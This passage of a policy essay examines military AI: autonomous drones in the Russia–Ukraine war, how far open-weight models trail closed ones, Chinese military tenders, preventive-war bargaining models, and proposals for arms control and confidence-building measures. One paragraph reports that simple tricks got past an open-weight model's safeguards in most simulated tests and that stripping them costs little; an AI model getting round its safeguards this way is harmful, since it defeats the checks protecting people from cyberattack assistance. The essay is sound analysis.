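On-board guidance arrived gradually. Frontliner dates the first widespread Russian guidance modules to 2024, and the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. By August 2026 a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, was selling its cheapest guidance module for $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Radio had also come back by then, in a form that is harder to jam. Russia had lost access to the Starlink satellite network and turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay signals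 to each other.

A rival's lead in AI may not be decisive, because the counter to an AI weapon may be something cheap that has no AI in it. The most effective early counter to jamming was to control drones through a spool of optical fibre, and these drones reached the front in large numbers before machine vision worked well.

### What captured drones revealed

Ukrainian and allied analysts took apart crashed examples of the V2U, a Russian drone that may choose its own targets, within months of its first appearance. Many of the parts were Chinese, Japanese or American, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. The drone was about 1.2 metres across, flew at 60 km/h for up to an hour and carried a 2.9 kg warhead.

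Commercial parts let a country with a weak electronics industry build a drone like this. Frontliner writes that Russia admits to shortages of chips and skilled people in its AI strategy, and that China supplies components and expertise. But the enemy can buy the same parts, which makes the drone easy to copy.

Wreckage reveals less about software than about hardware, and the V2U's processor did not show what its program could do. But a drone that flies without a signal has to carry its trained model on board. If one lands intact with its model unencrypted, the enemy gets the model too. Engineers could then test the model on thousands of pictures until they found a disguise that fooled it, which would be more useful than a copy.

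Each side has copied the other. Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia has been good at copying its ideas and mass-producing them after trials in several military districts, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). Russia led with fibre-optic drones, though, and Ukraine followed.

### Models that anyone can download

An enemy has to get hold of a drone before copying it, but anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model because its developer has published the trained parameters.

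In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. He found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

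The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because a published model doesn't improve. If a new model came out every four months and each was 64 days behind at release, a country that relied on them would be about four months behind on average. Epoch AI, a research group, found the same average for the early months of 2026 using a different index.

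The gap is wider in cyberattack skills. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, also Chinese, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, and its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so the gap has probably been shrinking.

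Anthropic's researchers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could do so (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at a few thousand dollars. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and the committees want restrictions on Chinese models, so both may be biased, but Epoch's and the British institute's figures are not far from theirs.

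All these estimates compare models that the public can use or at least knows about. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government with access to an unreleased model could have a lead longer than any published estimate.

Developers can copy some of the abilities of even a closed model by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

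### What China's military has asked for

The best public evidence of military interest in open-weight models comes from Chinese purchasing notices. McFaul and Bresnick, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have read thousands of them (*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). One buyer wanted a system that used DeepSeek to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a practice network for hackers) that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another buyer wanted DeepSeek for propaganda and "psychological attack".

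DeepSeek was the early favourite. Reuters saw a dozen military tenders in 2025 that indicated its use and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents in six months seeking tools based on DeepSeek's models. A notice from May 2026 named four families of models and required all of them to run on an internal network with no internet connection, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A model that exists only on a foreign company's servers can't meet that requirement.

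A purchasing notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the unit received the product or whether the product worked. The House committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

Armies also take time to adopt a model. The Pentagon needed about seven months just to replace Claude. If a model is three months behind when it is released and an army needs a year to choose, install and learn it, the army is fifteen months behind when it starts using it. Its rival faces the same problem, so the lag between two armies could be much longer or shorter than the lag between two laboratories, and nobody has measured it.

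### HMS Dreadnought

In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns, when most earlier battleships had four. Steam turbines also made it about three knots faster. No other navy had a comparable ship, but Dreadnought outclassed Britain's own older battleships as thoroughly as Germany's, and Britain had more of them. Critics complained that the Royal Navy had thrown away its greatest advantage and invited Germany to start again on nearly equal terms.

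The navy argued in its defence that somebody else would have built such a ship anyway. The US Congress had approved two battleships with only big guns in 1905, before Britain started building the Dreadnought. If the old fleet was going to lose its value whatever Britain did, it was better to be first.

Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in October 1909. Recent leads have been much shorter:

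| Advantage | First appearance | When a rival matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | December 1906 | October 1909 | 34 months |
| Fibre-optic drones in large numbers | August 2024 | Early 2025 | About 6 months |
| AI that builds complete cyberattacks | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| General ability of Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | November 2026 | 2 months |

The rows are not quite alike, because a navy that matched a rival's battleship had a ship it could fight with, but matching a model's test score doesn't give an army anything it can use in combat.

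Britain lost its monopoly on the dreadnought design but kept its naval lead because its shipyards built more of the ships than Germany's did. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16.

The United States, with its expensive ships and aircraft, is in a position similar to Britain's in 1906. If American engineers perfect a cheap autonomous weapon that can destroy such ships and aircraft, rivals may have a version within a year. But refusing to build one protects American ships only if nobody else builds one, and Ukraine, Russia and Iran are already working on cheap drones for their own reasons.

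### The temptation to use a brief lead

An army that expects to lose its advantage in six months has a reason to use it before then. That reason is particularly strong in cyberwarfare, because an attack that depends on an unknown flaw stops working when somebody fixes the flaw. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each month of finding and fixing it. The attacker then has a 53% chance of still being able to use the flaw after six months. If AI raises the defenders' chance to 30% a month, the attacker's falls to 12%. So better defence would make everyone safer in the long run, but could also persuade an attacker to use the flaw sooner.

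A short lead doesn't help much in a long war. Russia had fibre-optic drones largely to itself for about six months and did not win. A lead of that length is more dangerous if a government thinks it could achieve something quickly and then stop, for example by seizing an island or disabling a rival's air defences before a negotiation.

The holder can also use its lead for defence. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This gave them a head start on attackers who would soon have a similar model, though the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed.

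### When decline leads to war

A state may start a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later. War is destructive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives each what it would have won by fighting and avoids the damage. Robert Powell explained in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) why they may fail to reach one. The rising state would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and nobody can make it keep that promise.

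His condition compares the size of the shift in power with the cost of war. It uses these quantities:

- *B* is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future.
- *D* is what the declining state can expect from fighting now.
- *R* is what the rising state can expect if they fight now.
- *R′* is what the rising state can expect if they fight next year.
- *δ* is how much a benefit next year is worth today, as a fraction.

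War follows if *δR′* − *R* > *B* − *D* − *R*, that is, if the amount the rising state can get by force will soon grow by more than a war now would destroy.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that is worth 1 a year, and a benefit next year is worth 90% as much as the same benefit today. The territory is then worth 10 in total. War destroys 2 of this and leaves 8 for the winner. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so its expected payoff from war, *D*, is 5.6, and the rising state's, *R*, is 2.4.

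| | Slow decline | Fast decline |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning next year | 65% | 30% |
| *R′* | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| *δR′* − *R* | 0.12 | 2.64 |
| Most the declining state can get from a deal | 7.48 | 4.96 |
| What it can get by fighting now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Result | Peace | War |

In the slow case, the rising state can avoid war by giving up slightly more than 92% of this year's benefit and 52% of every later year's, which leaves the declining state better off than fighting would. The rising state keeps about 4.4, much more than the 2.4 it could expect from war.

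In the fast case, no offer can persuade the declining state not to fight now. From next year the rising state can get 5.6 by force, so it will never accept less. That leaves the declining state at most 4.4, which is worth 3.96 today. Even with all of this year's benefit, the declining state gets only 4.96, less than the 5.6 it can get by fighting now. A permanent split of 6 to 4 in the declining state's favour would leave both better off than war now, but the rising state would break the agreement next year.

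With these numbers, war is unavoidable if the declining state's chance of winning falls below about 39% within a year. If the chance stays above about 64%, the rising state can always offer enough to prevent war. Between those levels, whether the two states can reach a deal depends on how hard the rising state is likely to bargain later.

Most of the leads described above look too small to meet Powell's condition. A guidance module that raises a drone's hit rate doesn't cut the opposing army's chance of winning a war from 70% to 30%, especially if that army has the same module by the following spring. Fast copying also reassures a state that is behind, because it can expect to catch up. But it worries a state with a large lead, because its relative power will decline.

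### Nuclear weapons and a lead that keeps growing

Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive. If war would destroy 80% of a disputed stake worth 10, the declining state could expect only 1.4 from fighting today. Even a rising state certain to win next year could expect only 2, so the two states would still have plenty to bargain over.

The calculation changes if AI could let one state disarm the other. Suppose the rising state will be able to destroy its rival's nuclear forces next year and take everything without suffering any damage. The most its rival can get from a deal is then this year's benefit of 1. A ruinous war now, worth 1.4, would look slightly better, so fear of losing its secure second strike could lead the rival to start a war.

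Some writers expect such a lead to come from self-improving AI, which would let whoever builds it first pull further ahead instead of being copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others, the same problem Powell describes. They also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination.

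Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not attack even so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. They add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would make the dispute over the island more dangerous.

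Another view is that spies would soon steal whatever the leader had. If everyone believed that, the laggard would have less to fear, so a leader that boasts about its security could make the laggard more afraid.

### What rivals cannot count

Powell's model assumes that states know exactly how strong each side is. Real governments have to guess, and software makes it harder to guess accurately. Satellites can photograph missile launchers, and in 1961 their photographs helped convince American intelligence that the Soviet Union had at most 25 intercontinental missiles on launchers, when many Americans had feared hundreds. Photographs of a drone factory would show roughly how many drones leave it, but not whether new software had doubled their hit rate. Inspectors checking a promise about such software would have the same difficulty.

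AI therefore "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and the tests used instead are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win. In the example where everything is worth 10 and war leaves 8, two sides that each expect a 60% chance of victory can still make a deal, because each expects 4.8 from war and there is 10 to share. If each expects a 65% chance, each wants at least 5.2, and no division can satisfy both. A little more optimism on both sides is enough to cause a war, even if neither is in decline.

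A hidden attack can make the error worse. Rendall and his co-authors describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks. The rival knows it has an advantage but can't reveal it, because the state would then find and remove the intruder.

Uncertainty could also make each side think it is losing ground to the other. The leader might expect others to copy its software within months, while the laggard expects the leader to pull away. These forecasts can't both be right, but each gives the side that believes it a reason to fight early.

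Ignorance of what the enemy's software can do sometimes makes governments more careful, because a general might assume the worst and decide not to attack. That is a weak basis for peace, since it relies on both sides being pessimistic.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

A government can correct a rival's mistake about its capabilities by revealing them. This may deter an attack, but the rival also learns what to copy or counter.

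Suppose a government has a secret system that would give it an 80% chance of winning a war. If it keeps the system secret, there is a 20% chance that its rival will attack, and so a 4% chance that the government is attacked and loses. If it reveals the system, the chance of an attack falls to 10%, but the rival prepares and the government's chance of winning falls to 60%, so the chance that it is attacked and loses is still 4%. Revealing the system is better in this case because it halves the chance of war without raising the overall chance of defeat. If the rival could find a complete counter within weeks, keeping the system secret would probably be better.

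Whether a state should reveal a capability or hide it therefore depends on how easily a rival can respond. A state can reveal a factory that makes 10,000 interceptors a month, because a rival that knows about it still has to deal with the interceptors. But if the state reveals an unknown flaw in a rival's network, the rival can fix it. American planners could demonstrate Assault Breaker because the Soviet Union couldn't quickly build the same thing. They might hesitate to demonstrate an algorithm today, because a rival might be able to copy it quickly.

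A country can compromise by showing the result and hiding the method. Ukraine did this in December 2026, when it announced that it had intercepted a jet-powered drone head-on but gave few details. Ukraine is already at war, so it has less to gain from deterrence than a country at peace. But it needs money and weapons from its allies, and a video of a success may help it get them.

Keeping a weapon secret works only until someone uses it. An army that saves its best software for a war will surprise the enemy, but it will be relying on software it has never used against that enemy. The side that shows its weapons early gives away information, but it also learns from how the other side responds.

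### Factories, data and organisation

If rivals can copy any program within months, lasting advantages have to come from something other than software. One candidate is production, because a second factory takes about as long to build as the first, while software costs almost nothing to duplicate. Suppose one army has 1,000 drones that hit 60% of the time and its enemy has 2,000 that hit 45% of the time. The enemy gets 900 hits to the first army's 600 despite its worse software, and 1,200 once it copies the better program.

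Chips are another physical limit. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of Chinese military requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. They argue that restricting chips will slow the Chinese military. The requests suggest that the military still wants American chips despite an official push for Chinese ones. But they don't show how many it gets, so it's hard to tell how well the restrictions work.

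Data may stay useful for less time than its enthusiasts think. The head of the German army, Christian Freuding, says it "is like ammunition", but data goes out of date as weapons change. Thousands of videos of propeller-driven Shaheds are of limited use against a jet that flies three times as fast. Danylo Tsvok, who runs Ukraine's Defense AI Center, told The Strategist that AI systems need constant updates. A system for getting new videos from the front to engineers, and new software back to the front, is therefore probably a more lasting advantage than the data itself. Tsvok says that more than 200 Ukrainian companies are developing AI-enabled drones, and that over 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use at the front.

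Soldiers also learn things that nobody writes down, such as how to move under enemy drones or when to distrust a targeting program. This knowledge doesn't come with a downloaded model, as Kempkey and colleagues point out, but people who have it can take it elsewhere. Ukrainian counterintelligence has reportedly investigated whether men linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. But drone attacks by cartels in Mexico had risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports, so the cartels evidently had other ways to learn.

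The war in Ukraine gives mixed support to the idea that organisation matters most. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Russia narrowed the gap with Ukraine in 2025, partly by creating elite drone units and new ways of using them, but did not achieve a decisive breakthrough. The Institute for the Study of War judged that by April 2026 Ukraine had regained a drone advantage that was probably helping to stall Russian advances, and gave some of the credit to attacks on Russian air defences and to better interception (ISW, 2026). The advantage shifted twice in little more than a year, although both armies had many of the same kinds of drone throughout. This counts against the idea that the best design wins, but it also suggests that a lead in organisation can be fairly short-lived.

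A big enough jump in AI could undermine this argument. Unlike the $150 module on a drone, a model that could design better factories, train soldiers and reorganise supply lines might also give the first side to have it an advantage in production and organisation.

### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could compare the two armies before and after one copies the other. For example, if the design of fibre-optic drones mattered most, the two sides' hit rates should have moved closer together once both had them. If one side kept hitting more often with practically the same drone, the likelier reason would be training, supply or organisation. The armies probably have these figures but have not published them.

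Ukraine could run a cleaner test on its own forces by randomly assigning one of two guidance programs to each of a set of units with the same drones. It would need about 400 flights with each program to reliably tell a 60% hit rate from a 50% one, which is not many for an army that uses millions of drones. If hit rates differed much more between units than between programs, that would be good evidence that organisation matters more than software. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, has called for standard measures of how AI-enabled drones perform in battle, which a test like this would need.

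It would also help to know how long each army takes to deploy a new model. A historian with access to both sides' records could list when each capability first became available, when ordinary units had it, and when the enemy could counter it effectively. Being first would be worth very little if the enemy could usually counter a capability before most units had it. If most units had it a year before the enemy could counter it, a government might be tempted to use its advantage during that year.

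## Whether rivals can agree on limits

Governments that fear an accidental war or a rival's brief lead can try to agree on limits. They have agreed on many principles for military AI, but none of these agreements requires a major power to give up a weapon. The main obstacle to stronger limits is verification, because a drone that needs an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

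### What governments have promised

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsers promise to check that their military AI complies with international law, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators to resist automation bias, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also promise to keep the ability to switch off systems that don't work as intended.

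The promises are not legally binding, and each government judges for itself whether it is keeping them. They resemble what the Pentagon already required in Directive 3000.09, so the United States has to change little to keep them. The first draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left that out.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included a sentence saying so in its account of the meeting, but there are no inspections or penalties to enforce it. The statement also covers only the decision to launch, so a president who believed a machine's false alarm and ordered a nuclear strike would not have violated it.

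By the American account, Xi and Donald Trump reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, which is a much stricter rule. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A general who sends an armed swarm to patrol a border would satisfy the looser version, because a person launched the operation, but a flash war could still start once the swarm was in the air.

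The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. These resolutions mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and set up talks in New York. A separate resolution in December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI. The votes are good evidence of what most governments want, but the Assembly can only recommend, so its resolutions don't bind the few governments that are building the most advanced weapons.

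### The last night in Geneva

The most serious attempt at binding rules came in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The last weapon they banned was the blinding laser, in 1995.

By September 2026, more than 70 countries had accepted an expert group's draft text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

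At first, a clear majority at the conference backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the plan was weakened over the week. At around 2 a.m. on the final night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

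The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This commits them to two more years of work on a text, but they don't have to finish it, make it binding or hold back any weapon in the meantime. Any member can block the result.

Russia was the most determined opponent of binding rules. The United States also opposed them, but accounts of its conduct differ. Diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates were seeking consensus while Russia deliberately stalled, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, thinks both countries weakened the text and got what they wanted. Some governments that resisted a new law argued that existing humanitarian law is enough.

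China expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report. That may commit it to less than it seems, because in a 2022 paper China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban would change very little.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives nearly the same number midway through the conference. The campaign also counts 130 supporters worldwide. That total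 is probably higher because some of them don't belong to the convention or didn't speak at the conference.

### What an inspector could check

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. The two writers know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

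A permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ by only a few lines of code. Many remotely operated drones carry a camera and a processor for terminal guidance, and the same hardware can support software that picks its own targets. An inspector could examine the code and record its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, but the owner could load a different program as soon as the inspector left. Few armies would let a rival's experts read the code anyway, since the experts might learn how to fool it.

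If an army has 10,000 drones and 5% of them carry forbidden software, an inspector who checks 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that does. But if the army keeps the software on a server and plans to install it on the first day of a war, the inspector won't find it on any of the drones. Installing it across the force might take only a night, whereas rebuilding a banned missile force takes years.

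A rival that had already written and tested its own software could install it just as quickly, which would limit what the cheat gains. A ban on use might therefore lead every careful army to keep autonomous software ready, and the ban would then hold only until somebody felt desperate.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that governments could prove afterwards that a person had ordered an attack. The weapon's control system would record what the operator saw and did, then immediately send a digital fingerprint of the record to an international body. If someone later accused the government of using an autonomous weapon, it could produce the record, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had altered it since. The government would not have to share secrets in advance. But the record would show only that someone pressed a button, so a government could pass this check even if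 its operators approved everything the machine suggested.

How reliable verification must be depends on what a government would gain by cheating and lose if caught. If it would gain 1 unit from undetected cheating and lose 3 if caught, it will be tempted to cheat whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. Inspectors looking for hidden software may find it less often than that. A ship's crew would have a much higher chance of spotting an armed drone boat heading straight at them, so rules about behaviour are more promising than rules about code.

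### Six proposals

Most of the proposals below are confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications or hotlines that lower the risk of war by mistake. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, discusses several of them.

| Proposal | Trust needed | What a cheat would gain | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on some autonomous weapons | A lot | A weapon its rival lacks, until the rival responds | Spread, and speed if the ban is broad |
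| Autonomous incidents agreement | Little | A chance to intimidate or surprise a patrol | Speed |
| Hotline | Some | Time, if it passes off an attack as an accident | Escalation after an incident |
| Off-limits areas | Little, if they cover all armed drones | A few minutes' head start | Speed |
| Circuit breakers | None for a one-sided limit, a lot for a joint pause | Free shots at a force that has stopped firing | Speed |
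| Shared testing standards | Little | Earlier use of a less reliable weapon | Poor testing |

None of these limits would do much to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. A ban might stop law-abiding companies from selling them, but it would not stop someone from building one with a downloaded open-weight model and a cheap guidance module.

#### A ban on some weapons

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Governments that joined such a ban would stop buying and using these weapons, and their officers would risk prosecution for breaking it.

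Banning weapons that target people could save many lives, but it would do little to prevent a flash war. It would allow two swarms of uncrewed aircraft that shoot only at each other, although the rule about unpredictable systems might prohibit them. A ban that clearly covered the swarms might also cover an automated interceptor defending Kyiv from Shahed drones, and Ukraine would be very unlikely to accept that.

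Supporters could also leave the convention and write a treaty without needing other countries' consent, as others did with land mines in 1997. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the land-mine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Even a well-established ban can lose members when war looks likely, as when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the land-mine treaty because they feared Russia.

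#### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to stage mock attacks on each other, and to signal what they were doing. Their officers also met regularly to go over complaints.

A similar agreement for autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between armed drones and foreign ships, and forbid the drones from pointing weapons at anyone in peacetime. Drones might carry a mark or signal showing how autonomous they are. Before sending a drone into disputed waters, a navy could tell the other side how the drone would behave and what distance to keep from it.

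Nobody would need to inspect the software to tell whether a rule had been broken. If the limit was 500 metres and a drone boat came within 100 metres of a destroyer, its owner would have broken the rule whether a sailor or a program was steering. Governments also couldn't excuse a violation by blaming the computer. The marks are the weakest part, because a software update could make them false overnight.

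Rules about returning fire could help more. In the earlier model, in which each shot provokes *k* shots in reply, limiting return fire to one shot per shot detected would keep *k* at or below 1. If sensors missed some shots, *k* would fall below 1 and the exchange would tend to die out, unless the software kept making new mistakes. The other side could not confirm this limit in advance, but it would have good evidence after the first incident.

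Such an agreement does little against a government that wants a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, although the 1972 agreement was in force.

#### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which one of Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

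A call can help leaders decide what to do after the swarms have destroyed each other, when each government wonders whether the other meant to attack, but a call cannot stop an exchange that lasts twenty seconds.

The caller might be lying. A government that had attacked on purpose could blame a malfunction and ask its rival to hold fire, then use the pause to prepare a second attack. A caller who offered evidence, such as ordering other drones home while the rival watched on radar, would be more convincing.

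A hotline between rivals is useful only if both sides answer it. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

#### Limits on where automated forces may operate

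Keeping forces farther apart gives each side more time to react. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 15 minutes to cross a 50-kilometre buffer, and a jet drone at 550 km/h takes about five and a half minutes. Either may be long enough for an officer to check an alarm, whereas neighbouring swarms might leave only two seconds.

Radar can show that a drone is inside the buffer but not whether a person is controlling it. The rule should therefore keep out all armed drones, including those with pilots. This would make the rule easier to enforce but harder to accept, since armies would lose useful patrols along with dangerous ones. Governments would find it hardest to agree on a buffer around disputed territory, where it is most needed, because two governments that claim the same island will both want to patrol it. The rule also wouldn't limit cyberattacks, which don't have to cross the buffer.

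#### Circuit breakers for war

An army can build limits into its own software, even though no outside authority can halt a battle the way a stock exchange halts trading. For example, the software could stop a swarm after ten shots until an officer lets it continue.

A limit like this can work even if only one side has it. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and the limited swarm fires first by mistake. It can fire only ten shots in all, so the other swarm fires about 15 in reply, and the incident ends after about 25 shots. Without the limit, the total was about 170 by the tenth exchange and still growing. As long as the other side's software fires only in response to shots, a country can lower the risk of an accidental war without trusting its rival or asking it for anything.

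The limit is dangerous when the attack is real. An enemy who knew the number could send ten cheap decoys, wait for the pause and then attack. An army could keep the number secret, vary it, or exempt its missile defences. The limit also has to be inside the drone, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop and might go on fighting after a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, where armies fought because news of a peace treaty had not reached them.

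A joint pause, in which both forces stop when either government asks, would need much more trust, because the losing side could call one just to regroup.

#### Testing standards

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that governments publicly commit to rigorous testing, explain how they test, and share civilian research on AI safety. A country would benefit from a rival's better testing in peacetime, since a reliable drone is less likely to shoot at it by mistake, but in a war the same drone would be more likely to hit its intended target. Armies are therefore more likely to share general methods than to help a rival fix a particular weapon.

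### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point to a poor historical record. Before the First World War, the great powers tried to regulate submarines, poison gas and air attacks. Horowitz and Scharre write that the rules often fit the weapons poorly once they had matured, and that restraint frequently collapsed during the war even where both sides had wanted it. More recently, governments could not agree on basic definitions for cyberspace, and several rival sets of talks produced little.

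AI may be even harder to limit because private companies lead its development, it needs no missile fields, and it changes faster than diplomats can write agreements. Fujimoto and Benz, who favour arms control, concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come and recommend confidence-building measures as another tool. Nuclear limits are lapsing too, although warheads are much easier to count than software. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

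Cheating may also hurt some countries more than others. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are more likely to keep agreements, partly because their own bureaucracies enforce them. If so, a democracy that slowed its military AI program under a code of conduct could be badly exposed to a rival that only pretended to slow its own.

### The interest in avoiding an accident

These objections are strongest against bans and weakest against measures that help both sides. Two governments may want to defeat each other and still not want a false alarm caused by sunlight to start a war. Washington and Moscow could see the danger of a collision without trusting each other, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, less than three weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

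India and China are a more mixed example. Their border agreements did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but soldiers mostly fought without firearms, as the agreements required. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down. The soldiers could see whether the other side was carrying guns, but they could not have checked a drone's software by looking at it.

Russia's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that a government can reject limits on weapons and still be willing to discuss accidents. In the same week that Russia refused to "negotiate" in Geneva, Vladimir Putin agreed with Trump and Xi to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). Agreeing to talk commits a government to very little, so the agreement is weak evidence that Russia would accept even modest rules for its drones.

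The shared interest also has limits, because some governments benefit from danger. A weaker state may want its enemy to fear that a crisis could escalate, so that the enemy keeps its distance. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety rules at sea would mainly make it easier for American forces to patrol near China's coast. If China thinks the risk of an accident deters some of those patrols, it will want something in return for reducing that risk, such as fewer patrols.
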